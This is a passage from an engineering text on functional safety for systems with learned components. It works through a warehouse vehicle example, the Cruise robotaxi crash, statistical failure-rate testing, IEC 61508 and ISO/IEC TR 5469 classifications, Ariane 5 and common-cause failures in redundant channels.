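| Unavoidable-failure set | Hazardous, because the vehicle needs 2.6 m | Not hazardous, because it needs 1.6 m |

Functional safety and ISO 21448 divide hazards by cause, which helps an organisation decide which team should prevent them. STPA and control theory instead use the state itself, whatever caused it. This is more useful at run time, because a worker is in equal danger whether a worn brake or a puddle lengthens the stopping distance.

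The other disagreement concerns the surroundings. The unavoidable-failure set is exact, but only for the motion and disturbances in the engineers' model. In STPA, analysts consider what the worst case might be, but the method doesn't define a boundary for a monitor to check. A practical compromise is to call a state of the system and its surroundings hazardous if it can lead to harm under conditions the designers must account for. The designers can use STPA to choose those conditions and control theory to calculate which states are hazardous under them.

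### What a monitor needs from a definition

A monitor can act only on what its sensors measure. The warehouse monitor receives distance and speed but not the floor's grip, so it cannot apply a threshold that depends on grip. The designers could add a water sensor or ask staff to switch the vehicle to a wet-floor setting. They could also assume the worst grip at all times and use 2.6 m everywhere, but the vehicle would then make many unnecessary stops on dry days. The Bureau of Indian Standards report warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely mimics the limiter, leaving no reason to use the learned component.

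The threshold also needs a margin for errors and delays. Suppose the scanner can overestimate a distance by 0.1 m and its reading can be 0.1 s older than the designers assumed. At 2 m/s, that delay adds another 0.2 m of error. These illustrative figures raise the wet-floor threshold from 2.6 m to 2.9 m.

People also move, so a definition needs some model of their movement. ZVEI's account of driverless transport vehicles requires the vehicle to stop before touching a standing person. If the worker instead walks towards the warehouse vehicle at 1 m/s, she covers 2.4 m while it reacts for 0.4 s and brakes for 2 s. The threshold becomes 5.3 m, more than three times the original 1.6 m. Halving the vehicle's speed to 1 m/s would lower the threshold to 2.4 m, so designers may prefer a slower vehicle to one that stops for everyone within five metres.

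No threshold protects against everything a person could do. If a model put no limit on a person's movement, nearly every state would be hazardous, so designers have to set a limit and justify it. Cano and colleagues do this explicitly for a car between two walls. In each turn the environment can push the car off course, but always by less than the controller's largest possible move.

Finally, the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state from the boundary of the hazardous states. According to clause 10.2.2 of the ISO/IEC technical report, the detection decision in a system with dynamics must ensure that a safe state is reachable without violating a constraint on the way. Otherwise, inertia or instability could carry the system into danger after the backup controller takes over. For the same reason, limiting the policy's commands is not enough. Even if a rule forbids the policy to command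 any speed above zero when a worker is near, the vehicle keeps rolling while it slows.

Park and colleagues define a "safe control invariant set", which contains no failure states and in which every state has some command that keeps the system in the set. For many robots, it consists of states in which the robot stands still. They add that a check relying on braking must look further ahead than the stopping time. The warehouse vehicle needs 1.3 s to stop on a dry floor and 2.3 s on a wet one. A check that looks 2 s ahead would cover the whole stop on a dry floor, but on a wet floor it would end with the vehicle still moving at 0.3 m/s and could miss a collision just afterwards.

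### When stopping is not safe

The warehouse vehicle is an easy case because it can stop almost anywhere. ZVEI states that a machine with no safe switched-off state cannot respond safely to a fault by switching off. ZVEI's method is for ordinary machinery and excludes systems with more than two channels, which ZVEI associates with aviation and process plants.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, so its safe states are all states of continued, controlled flight. An invariant set can include these states because it requires only that some command keeps the aircraft safe. But fuel runs out, so no airborne state is safe forever. A better definition would depend on whether the aircraft can still reach a runway. For example, an aircraft with 60 minutes of fuel that is 40 minutes from the nearest usable runway has a 20-minute margin. If that runway closes and the next one is 70 minutes away,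 the aircraft immediately enters a hazardous state, even though its engines, altitude and speed are unchanged.

Stopping can also create a different hazard. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, and the driver behind takes one second to react. If the front car brakes hard, the rear car covers 20 m before its driver brakes, so with equal brakes it will hit the front car. If an obstacle ahead leaves the front car no alternative to hard braking, the front car can't avoid both collisions, although it could avoid either one alone by braking for the obstacle or keeping its speed for the car behind. Designers who calculate the unavoidable states for each danger separately will miss such states.

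The warehouse vehicle has the same problem with its load. Suppose an emergency brake could slow it at 4 m/s² on a dry floor, stopping it in 1.1 m instead of 1.6 m, but would throw the pallet off the forks. If a worker were 1.3 m away, the vehicle could avoid hitting her or keep its load, but not both. Most people would sacrifice the pallet, unless another worker stood where it would land. A definition that covers only collisions is not enough to decide between them, and one that covers falling loads needs more information. Cano and colleagues show that a limit on acceleration depends on three successive positions, because calculating a speed takes two positions and calculating a change of speed takes a third.

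### The Cruise collision

A robotaxi collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when a fallback acts on a wrong assessment of the situation. Cruise (2024), which operated the car, published the report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

A human-driven Nissan travelling at about 35 km/h hit a pedestrian in the lane next to the robotaxi's. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 0.78 s before the robotaxi hit her. When she landed, the robotaxi was 6.55 m from the point of contact and travelling at about 30 km/h. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have had to request braking by then to avoid touching her. It began to brake 0.25 s before contact.

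The robotaxi entered the unavoidable-failure set almost as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane. Whether it was already in a hazardous state before then depends on the model of other people. The robotaxi's software predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked whether they would conflict with its own, but did not consider that the two might collide. A definition that included this possibility could have treated the robotaxi's state as hazardous several seconds earlier. Exponent nevertheless concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) puts more weight on the missed opportunities to brake earlier, which could have prevented the contact or made it less severe.

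The fallback then made things worse. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 s after contact, with the pedestrian underneath it. Its collision detection system had wrongly identified a side impact. For side impacts, the software called for a stop in the outermost lane, whereas an emergency stop would have kept the car in place. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the location. About 0.05 s after stopping, the car moved off again and dragged the pedestrian about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

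Koopman describes this manoeuvre as an attempt to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite its name, this condition is not always the safest option available. Stopping at the side of the road is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, because other cars can pass. But here a person was under the car, so staying where it was would have been far safer than moving anywhere.

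The software lacked the information to recognise this exception. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its lidar (laser-based distance sensors). A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent also found that the software's intermittent classification of her as a pedestrian did not contribute to its decision to move, because it responded the same way after a collision with anything other than a vehicle. The error was in where the software located her, so better recognition of pedestrians alone would not have corrected the response.

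According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure as a source of the crash. He takes this as a reason to account for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. The mislabelled map was an error, but Koopman argues that a system must withstand such errors because they are inevitable.

### Software agents

A software agent can do harm without moving anything. *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides on system safety, defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, and its examples include damaged reputations and legal entanglements. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, also counts the loss of a mission. STPA can therefore be applied to a system for which there is no physical distance to harm to measure, if its designers first specify which losses matter.

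Suppose the warehouse also uses an agent that orders stock from suppliers without human approval. A hazardous state might be one in which the agent could, before someone stops it, cause more damage than the firm can bear or reverse. The damage it could cause between its first bad order and staff withdrawing its access would be the equivalent of the vehicle's stopping distance.

For example, if the agent can place ten orders a minute at up to €500 each, and staff need six minutes to notice a problem and cut off its access, it could spend €30,000 before they stop it. If the firm can bear a loss of only €20,000, the agent is in a hazardous state from the moment it starts work with those permissions, even if every order so far has been sensible. A limit of €300 per order would reduce the possible loss to €18,000. These figures are illustrative, but a monitor could measure the agent's actual permissions,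 rate of action and spending limit, and the time staff need to intervene.

Whether a loss can be undone would matter as much as the money involved. Deleting a stock record is a minor problem if staff can restore it from last night's backup, but a serious one if the agent can also delete the backup. The state "the agent can delete the records and every backup" is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a hazardous state. It occurs before anything is deleted, which leaves time to remove a permission.

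These substitutes are weaker than a stopping distance. Engineers can measure the friction of a floor, but they have no equation for how a supplier, a customer or another program will respond to an agent's message. A sequence of individually harmless actions may also cause harm. An agent's job may include reading a customer list and writing to an outside address, but the two actions together could leak the list. A monitor would miss this if it judged each action separately, so the monitor needs a record of earlier actions. The properties that Cano and colleagues study look back over a fixed number of past states. An agent could copy the list on Monday and send it on Friday, so designers may struggle to decide how far back the record should go.

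Another possible substitute is unfamiliarity. A monitor can compare each input with the training data and raise an alarm when the input differs too much. One reason to do so, according to the ISO/IEC technical report, is that developers usually cannot verify a model's behaviour on inputs unlike those it learned from. But unfamiliarity indicates that nobody has tested the agent in such a case, not how much harm could follow. An unfamiliar order for office chairs may be harmless, while a familiar-looking payment request may be fraudulent.

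### Why more layers cannot correct a shared definition

Suppose the warehouse owner responds to the wet-floor accident by fitting two more scanners, so that any one of the three can stop the vehicle. The hardware fault tolerance is now 2, but the scanners will fail together. When the vehicle next approaches a worker on a wet floor at 2 m/s, none of the three programs will command a stop until she is 1.6 m away, which is too late.

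The earlier calculation for two scanners assumed that 10% of failures would affect both channels. For a wrong threshold that both programs share, the proportion is 100%, and adding more scanners would not lower it.

Different technology would not help either if the designers gave it the same threshold. A radar might work in dust that blocks the laser scanner, but it would also command a stop at 1.6 m. A mathematical proof that the fallback always stops within 1.6 m could be correct for a deceleration of 2 m/s² and still not apply to a wet floor. The interlock's limit of 2 m/s would also depend on a dry floor if the designers chose it because the vehicle could stop in 1.6 m from that speed.

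A layer can compensate for a wrong definition of a hazardous state only if it responds to something other than that definition. In the Cruise collision, the pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the rotation of one rear wheel stopped matching that of the others. A check on the wheels put the car into a degraded state about 5.8 s after contact and brought it to a halt. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 m. The check worked without correct information about where she was, but could act only once the car was already dragging her.

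For the warehouse vehicle, the more direct remedy is to test the brakes on a wet floor and correct the definition of the hazardous state. Raising the threshold from 1.6 m to 2.6 m would let a single scanner stop the vehicle before it hits the standing worker, whereas adding two scanners at the old threshold would not.

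## Whether systematic failures can be given a rate or a level

The monitor's 1.6 m threshold is a systematic fault. For a standing worker, it is always too short on a wet floor and always long enough on a dry one. Engineers disagree about whether a fault like this can have a failure rate. If it can't, the failure-rate bands behind the SILs have no meaning for design faults in conventional software, let alone for a learned policy.

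### The argument against a rate

The argument has four steps:

1. A systematic fault is either present in a design or absent from it.
2. If it is present, it causes a failure every time its trigger occurs and never at other times.
3. It therefore has no failure rate.
4. Grades that depend on failure rates therefore do not apply to it.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that software does not corrode or suffer from fatigue. They regard 1 or 0 as the natural answer to an engineer who wants a reliability figure for a program. They also cite a warning in DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, that safety analysts should not treat its software levels as failure rates.

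Both sides accept the first two steps, which follow from the definition of a systematic failure, but they disagree about the third. The second step is true only if the trigger includes what the program did earlier. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. The input may be the same every time, so the trigger must include the counter's value.

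### Probability under an operating profile

Ladkin and Littlewood, whose 2016 paper Daniels and Tudor criticise, agree that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. But nobody knows when they will recur, so failures in use are unpredictable even though each has a fixed cause, and a probability can describe how often they happen. Hardware failures are similar. A contactor welds shut because of particular currents and temperatures, and engineers call the failure random because they cannot track those causes.

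On this view, the third step confuses the probability of failure once the trigger has occurred, which is 1, with the probability of failure on the next demand. Nobody knows beforehand whether that demand will include the trigger, so its probability of failure is the probability that it will.

That probability depends on the operating profile, which describes the situations a system meets in use and how often it meets each one. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, give the formula for a neural network:

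failure probability = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x)

The sum covers every possible input x. N(x) is the network's output, f(x) is the correct output, and O(x) is the probability of meeting x in use. The term 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. It involves no chance, which agrees with the first two steps of the argument. All the randomness comes from O(x). Bensalem and colleagues note that the result is equivalent to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508.

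Suppose the warehouse vehicle's policy fails whenever a worker in grey overalls kneels beside a grey pallet, and never otherwise. Suppose also that this scene makes up one in 5,000 of the vehicle's encounters with people. Its failure probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. In a second warehouse, where everyone wears grey and the scene makes up one encounter in 50, the probability is 2 × 10⁻². The policy is the same in both, so a failure probability means little unless the developer also states the operating profile.

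Such a probability is also less useful than a hardware failure rate, because failures across a fleet are not independent. In a fleet of 100 vehicles, contactors wear out at different times, but every vehicle runs the same policy. If that policy handles people in grey overalls badly, and the company issues grey overalls to all its staff on the same day, the whole fleet becomes more dangerous at once.

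### The cost of failure-free testing

The reply to the third step succeeds in principle, but someone still has to measure the probability. The simplest method is to run a system through many representative demands and see whether it ever fails. If its failure probability were p, it would survive n independent demands with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p, the tester needs enough demands to bring this chance down to 5%:

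(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than p takes about 3/p demands without a failure. The exact number is 2,995 for p = 10⁻³ and 29,956 for p = 10⁻⁴. The same approximation works for rates, so a claim of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour takes about 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours. That is roughly 3,400 years of continuous running for one vehicle, or 34 years for a fleet of 100. The 95% describes the test, which a system worse than the claim would pass at most one time in 20.

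Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table for existing software from Annex D of IEC 61508-7. At 95% confidence, the table requires the following failure-free history.

| SIL | Demands, for a low-demand function | Hours, for a high-demand or continuous function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 × 10⁹ |

These figures are for the strict end of each band. For example, showing only that the hourly rate is below 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2 would take a tenth of the time in the table.

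The demands column does not suit the warehouse vehicle, although its tests look short enough to run. At the earlier illustrative rate of one demand every ten minutes, the monitor would receive 2,995 demands in about 21 days. If it passed them all, its developer could claim a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand. At six demands an hour, that limit allows about one failure a week. To meet the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the monitor could fail on at most one demand in 6 million. Demonstrating this would take 18 million demands, or 3 million hours.

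A single failure lengthens the testing further. If the developer leaves the fault in place, supporting a claim of 10⁻³ takes about 4,740 demands instead of 2,995. If the developer removes the fault, the system has changed and the count returns to zero. Daniels and Tudor explain that 10,000 hours without a failure are much better evidence than 10,000 hours in which engineers found and fixed ten faults, because after ten faults they should expect more.

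Those who favour statistical testing recognise this limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour prompted their earlier work. By the calculation above, demonstrating such a probability would take about 340,000 years of testing on one machine. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concluded that better statistics would not solve the problem, and that developers who reached such a goal would not know it until the product had been used very extensively. The two sides therefore agree about the most demanding claims but disagree about modest ones, such as 10⁻³ per demand, for which testing is feasible.

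Littlewood later proposed a way to reduce the testing needed for software that may be "possibly perfect", meaning free of faults. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of containing any fault, and would fail on at most one demand in 1,000 if it did. Its overall failure probability is then at most 10⁻⁵, although testing alone has shown only 10⁻³. The idea could suit the monitor's program, which is short enough for an engineer to check line by line. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that it suits learned models, whose failures are too easy to find. Even for the monitor, it covers only departures from the specification, so it does not cover the 1.6 m threshold.

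### Retraining and changed surroundings

Failure-free testing assumes that the probability of failure is the same on every demand. Daniels and Tudor consider this assumption unjustified for most software. After 65,535 successful runs of the program with the 16-bit counter, the test data would support a claim that its failure probability is at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, yet the next run is certain to fail. A program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours before its first failure, on 29 February 2020. Testing more copies doesn't help, because a million copies that run for an hour each provide a million hours of data but no evidence about the second hour.

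These tests did not represent real use, because they left out the counter's last value and the leap day, but the testers would have had to suspect the fault to know what was missing. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may be reasonable for a software interlock made of simple logic with no stored data. The vehicle's monitor program comes close to this, since it compares the present distance with a threshold for the present speed. Statistical testing is therefore easiest to defend for the monitor layer, which engineers can also check by reading the code.

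The assumption fails for the policy when its surroundings change. Suppose the developer tests the policy on 2,995 encounters in the first warehouse, where it fails on one encounter in 5,000. It has a 55% chance of passing, and the resulting claim of at most 10⁻³ would be true there. In the second warehouse, it would fail about 60 times in the same number of encounters, a failure probability 20 times the claimed maximum. Neither the vehicle nor the test record would show the change.

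ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, the inputs in use differ from those in training, for example when the workers put on winter jackets. In concept drift, the relationship between an input and the correct output changes. If the floor is wet, for example, a distance reading of 2 m requires a stop that it did not require when the floor was dry.

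Retraining changes the policy. When programmers edit a conventional program, they can sometimes show that the edit cannot affect a safety function, and so keep the earlier test results. Showing this is much harder with a network. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles others. For example, five hundred new images of workers in grey might change how the policy responds to workers in yellow, in which case the earlier results would no longer apply.

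A fleet of 100 vehicles running continuously collects about 73,000 hours a month. If the developer retrains the policy every month and must start collecting evidence again each time, even a version that never fails can only support a claim of at most 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. That is not enough for SIL 1, which requires a rate below 10⁻⁵.

Developers can save some effort by testing dangers separately, but only for triggers that someone has already thought of. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events in the test data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. For example, a developer could retrain the policy on grey overalls and then stage 2,995 varied scenes with kneeling workers beside grey pallets. If the policy handled them all, its failure probability in such scenes would be at most 10⁻³, with 95% confidence. These scenes would then contribute at most 2 × 10⁻⁷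 failures per encounter in the first warehouse and 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the second, without a new test for each building.

Simulation can also supply many encounters cheaply. But Bensalem and colleagues caution that photorealistic images are not necessarily realistic, and developers must show that the policy responds to simulated images as it would to real ones.

### Systematic capability

IEC 61508 largely avoids these problems by grading design faults without measuring them. Its grade is systematic capability (SC), which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. SC 2, for example, expresses confidence that an element is free enough of systematic faults for a SIL 2 function. The confidence applies only to a specified function, and only if the user follows the element's safety manual. An element can earn the grade in three ways:

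- Under Route 1S, the developers use methods that the standard prescribes for avoiding and controlling systematic faults.
- Under Route 2S, the element is "proven in use", which means that records of earlier operation show it to be dependable enough.
- Under Route 3S, which is only for existing software, assessors examine a program that its developers did not write to the standard and decide whether the evidence is good enough.

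Route 1S is the usual way for new software, and the monitor's program could follow it. The second edition of Part 3 (IEC, 2010) grades the methods by the systematic capability (SC) the software needs, so a program for SC 3 must generally meet stricter demands than one for SC 1. No formula connects the methods to a failure probability, so the grade depends on a judgement that careful development produces fewer faults.

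Aviation offers some support for that judgement. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed to DO-178B or its successor but implemented its requirements incorrectly. Tudor's company sells tools for mathematically verifying software, so he has a commercial interest in rigorous development, but the record covers a worldwide fleet of about 27,000 jets.

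The record is weaker evidence about the requirements themselves. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway after its ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. The software waited until both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight, as its requirements specified. This condition was in effect an interlock, and it delayed the braking that the aircraft needed.

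Route 2S depends on the same statistics as failure-free testing. The operating records must describe the same version of the software in similar use, so a policy that its developer retrains every month would never accumulate enough records. According to IEC, the third edition of Part 7 includes new wording, explanations and examples for the annex on proven use.

Route 3S could suit a driver or communications library in the scanner. For the third edition of Part 3, IEC has moved the detailed requirements for reusing software from a 2016 specification into the standard, and extended them to SC 3 and SC 4. An assessor could not easily apply these requirements to the policy, because the assessment still needs a statement of what the software must do.

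### Methods that need a written specification

Many methods in IEC 61508-3 compare a program with a detailed statement of this kind, but a learned policy does not have one. An annex to TR 5469 discusses how these methods could apply to AI.

| Method | What it relies on | Difficulty with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing each requirement to the design | A list of separate requirements | "Detect every person" does not list every case, such as someone in a wheelchair |
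| Coding standards | Source code that people can review | They apply to the software libraries but hardly to the trained model |
| Structural test coverage | Code whose parts correspond to different behaviours | Full coverage of the code leaves most possible images untested |
| Formal proof | A precise property and a program small enough to analyse | Engineers can prove properties of parts, but hardly of the whole |
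| Probabilistic testing | A target probability and suitable test data | It applies, with the costs and assumptions described above |

Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, shows the problem most clearly. The monitor's program might have one branch for an object inside the threshold and another for an object outside it, and tests that run both check two different behaviours. But a typical neural network performs the same operations on every image, so a single photograph of an empty aisle could exercise nearly all its code without testing how it responds to an object.

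Probabilistic testing is the only method in the table that doesn't examine the model's inner workings or compare them with detailed requirements. According to Daniels and Tudor, Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends it, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, which requires the most tests.

The second edition of Part 3 also has an entry for "artificial intelligence – fault correction". It makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and advises against the technique at SIL 2 to SIL 4, although developers may still use it if they justify doing so. The entry concerns AI that helps a safety system deal with faults, and doesn't forbid a learned policy in the equipment that the safety system protects. TR 5469 lists the entry as under review for future editions.

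Those editions are close to publication. National committees voted on a draft of Part 3 between February and May 2025, and IEC's schedule shows the final text reaching the approval stage on 1 June 2026. Voting on Parts 1 and 7 is due to close on 13 November, and the 2010 edition remains current in the meantime. BSI's drafts of Parts 1 and 3 both cover AI of technology class I.

### Usage levels and technology classes

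The technology classes come from TR 5469, which combines them with a scale of usage levels that describes the AI's role. In the table below, every example except the policy is a hypothetical addition to the vehicle.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | It is in a safety system and can make the function's decisions automatically | A network that reads the laser scan and commands a stop |
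| A2 | It is in a safety system but cannot make those decisions automatically | A network that checks the scanner's window for dirt |
| B1 | It only helps to develop a safety system, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A learning tool that generates the monitor's stopping program |
| B2 | It only helps to develop a safety system, and no automatic decision results from it | A tool that suggests test scenes to engineers |
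| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The driving policy, which changes how often the monitor must act |
| D | It is outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A network on an isolated computer that plans battery charging |

For technology class I, developers can use existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary safety. For class III, no known methods achieve the necessary safety.

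A class applies to one element of a system, so the policy's software libraries could be in class I while its trained model is in class II or III. A learned element can still be in class I. For example, if engineers fit a straight line to 200 brake tests to estimate how stopping distance depends on load, they can check the line's two parameters against physics and treat the result like any other formula.

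The usage level and the class together determine what a developer must do.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing safety concepts | Apply existing concepts and additional requirements for that level | No suitable methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing safety concepts | Apply existing safety concepts | Apply existing safety concepts |

At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only during development. At level D, it may also learn during operation. TR 5469 offers the scheme as an example, and none of its levels or classes is a failure rate or a SIL.

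The scanner monitor falls outside this scheme because its program contains no AI. Its developer can use IEC 61508 or a machinery standard directly. If the developer replaced the program with a neural network, the monitor would fall under level A1, and probably class II or III, even if the scanner and its job stayed the same.

The policy seems to belong at level C as long as its failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable, which that level requires. TR 5469 gives AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system as an example of level C. However, the scanner misses loads that jut out above its scanning plane. If the safety case relies on the policy's cameras to avoid those loads, the policy is performing a safety function and belongs at level A1.

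The class matters just as much. The developer could argue for class II by identifying tests, data checks and other methods that make the policy safe enough for its role. If the argument fails, the policy is in class III, and the scheme has no method for using it at level C. The developer would then have a strong incentive to claim level D by arguing that the monitor and interlock are electrically separate from the policy's computer. Electrical separation is not enough to justify level D, because the policy still affects the demand rate.

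The additional requirements for class II are to come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, and there are also proposals for integrity levels specific to AI.

### Arguments in place of levels for road vehicles

The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends alternative safety arguments where AI cannot follow the methods in conventional standards. The car industry has begun to standardise such arguments. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It does not cover the vehicle's hazard analysis, which developers carry out under other standards.

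ISO/PAS 8800's guidance corresponds to TR 5469's usage levels A1, A2 and C, but the document does not use TR 5469's classes or usage levels to set its requirements. ISO considers it impossible to specify in detail which processes or product features would make the remaining risk low enough, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Developers must instead write an assurance argument for each project, supported by evidence about the data, design, tests and operation.

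The specification does not apply to the warehouse vehicle, but its approach shows what such an argument could contain. The developer would state where the vehicle may operate, which scenes the training data covers, how often the policy failed in tests, and which dangers the scanner and interlock address. The test results could include a failure probability if the developer also stated its operating profile.

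ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to re-evaluate the argument while the vehicles are in use, and lists retraining, revalidation and reapproval among the activities after release. In the warehouse, new grey overalls or a leaking pipe would be reason to re-examine the argument even if the vehicle had not failed.

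## When a second channel adds tolerance

If an engineer cannot show that one channel is free of systematic faults, adding a second helps only if the two don't fail together. Ariane 5, a European rocket, had two channels for measuring its movement. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, both stopped almost simultaneously, and the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence.

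### The identical backup on Ariane 5

The two channels were inertial reference systems, units that calculate attitude and velocity from gyroscopes and accelerometers. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the flight computer would switch to the other if the active one failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened:

1. Each unit calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.
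2. The value was too large to convert. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, which has a much lower horizontal velocity early in its flight.
3. The failed conversion raised a software exception, and the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception.
4. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit followed one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later, for the same reason.
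5. The flight computer read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, because they believed that physical limits or a large margin kept the other three small enough. Nobody tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the specification.

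The pair had a hardware fault tolerance of 1, since either unit could have taken over if a circuit in the other had broken. It had no tolerance of the conversion error, which would have shut down a third identical unit too. The Board attributes the shutdown rule to a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. Switching off a unit with a broken part is sensible when a working backup is available, but here the rule switched off two units with no broken parts. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) quotes the Board's conclusion that the loss of guidance was due to "specification and design errors" in the software.

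Identical copies of a program can sometimes tolerate a design fault. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines. The second copy tolerated 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only in particular internal states and the two machines were rarely in the same state. In a separate experiment, researchers reran a program after it failed, using a slightly different input. The chance that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

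Two copies of the warehouse vehicle's policy that share a camera would fail on the same inputs, as the Ariane units did. If each copy had its own camera, one at each front corner, one might see a kneeling worker against the floor while the other sees her against a grey pallet. That could help, but the range of 0 to 99% is a reason to test it before relying on it.

### The beta factor

Engineers already allow for some causes that disable two channels at once. IEC 61508-6 does so with the beta factor, the share of a channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other channel. For example, a voltage surge on a shared supply could disable both of the vehicle's scanners. Designers estimate beta with a checklist that lowers the estimate for measures such as separate cable routes, different technologies and good maintenance procedures.

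Suppose that two scanners score well enough for a beta of 5%, half the value in the earlier calculation. Each has 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous undetected failures per hour, either can stop the vehicle, and staff test both once a year (every 8,760 hours). The pair can then fail in two ways:

- One cause blinds both scanners. This happens at 0.05 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- The scanners fail separately between two tests. Each does so at 0.95 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 4.75 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Averaged over the year, the chance that a given scanner has already failed unnoticed is 4.75 × 10⁻⁷ × 4,380, or about 0.2%. Multiplying this by the other scanner's failure rate, and doubling because either may fail first, gives about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

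The pair's total failure rate is 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about one eighteenth of the rate for a single scanner. Common causes account for 93% of it. Monthly tests would cut the rate from independent failures to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour but hardly change the total, and a third scanner wouldn't help much either, so designers who want a better pair should look for common causes first.

Suppose the vehicle carries two computers, each with its own trained policy, and the designers estimate a beta of 5% from the cables, power supplies and cooling. This figure concerns how often the two computers break together. The checklist has no questions about whether the policies share training photographs, the people who labelled them, or the pretrained network they started from. The calculation also multiplies beta by a random hardware failure rate, which excludes mistakes that come from training.

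### Why separate teams fail on the same demands

The obvious remedy is to have two teams build the channels separately. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to one specification, and the system compares or combines the outputs. Such programs may not fail independently. If they did, two programs that each had a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand would fail together on one demand in a million.

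Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic. They treat each program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write. For a demand x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it, which is a measure of its difficulty. The probability of joint failure follows in four steps:

1. On demand x, one randomly drawn program fails with probability θ(x).
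2. The teams work separately, so two programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)².
3. Averaged over the demands that occur in use, the failure probability is E[θ] for one program and E[θ²] for the pair.
4. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second term is zero if every demand is equally difficult and positive otherwise. So when some demands are harder than others, even programs from completely separate teams fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

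Suppose that two programs each fail with probability 0.1 on the same hard 1% of demands and never fail on the rest. Each program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 10⁻⁶, but the actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴. The first program fails only on the hard demands, so when it fails, the chance that the second fails too rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

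| How difficulty varies | One program fails | Both programs fail | Improvement from the second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every demand has difficulty 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
| 1% of demands have difficulty 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
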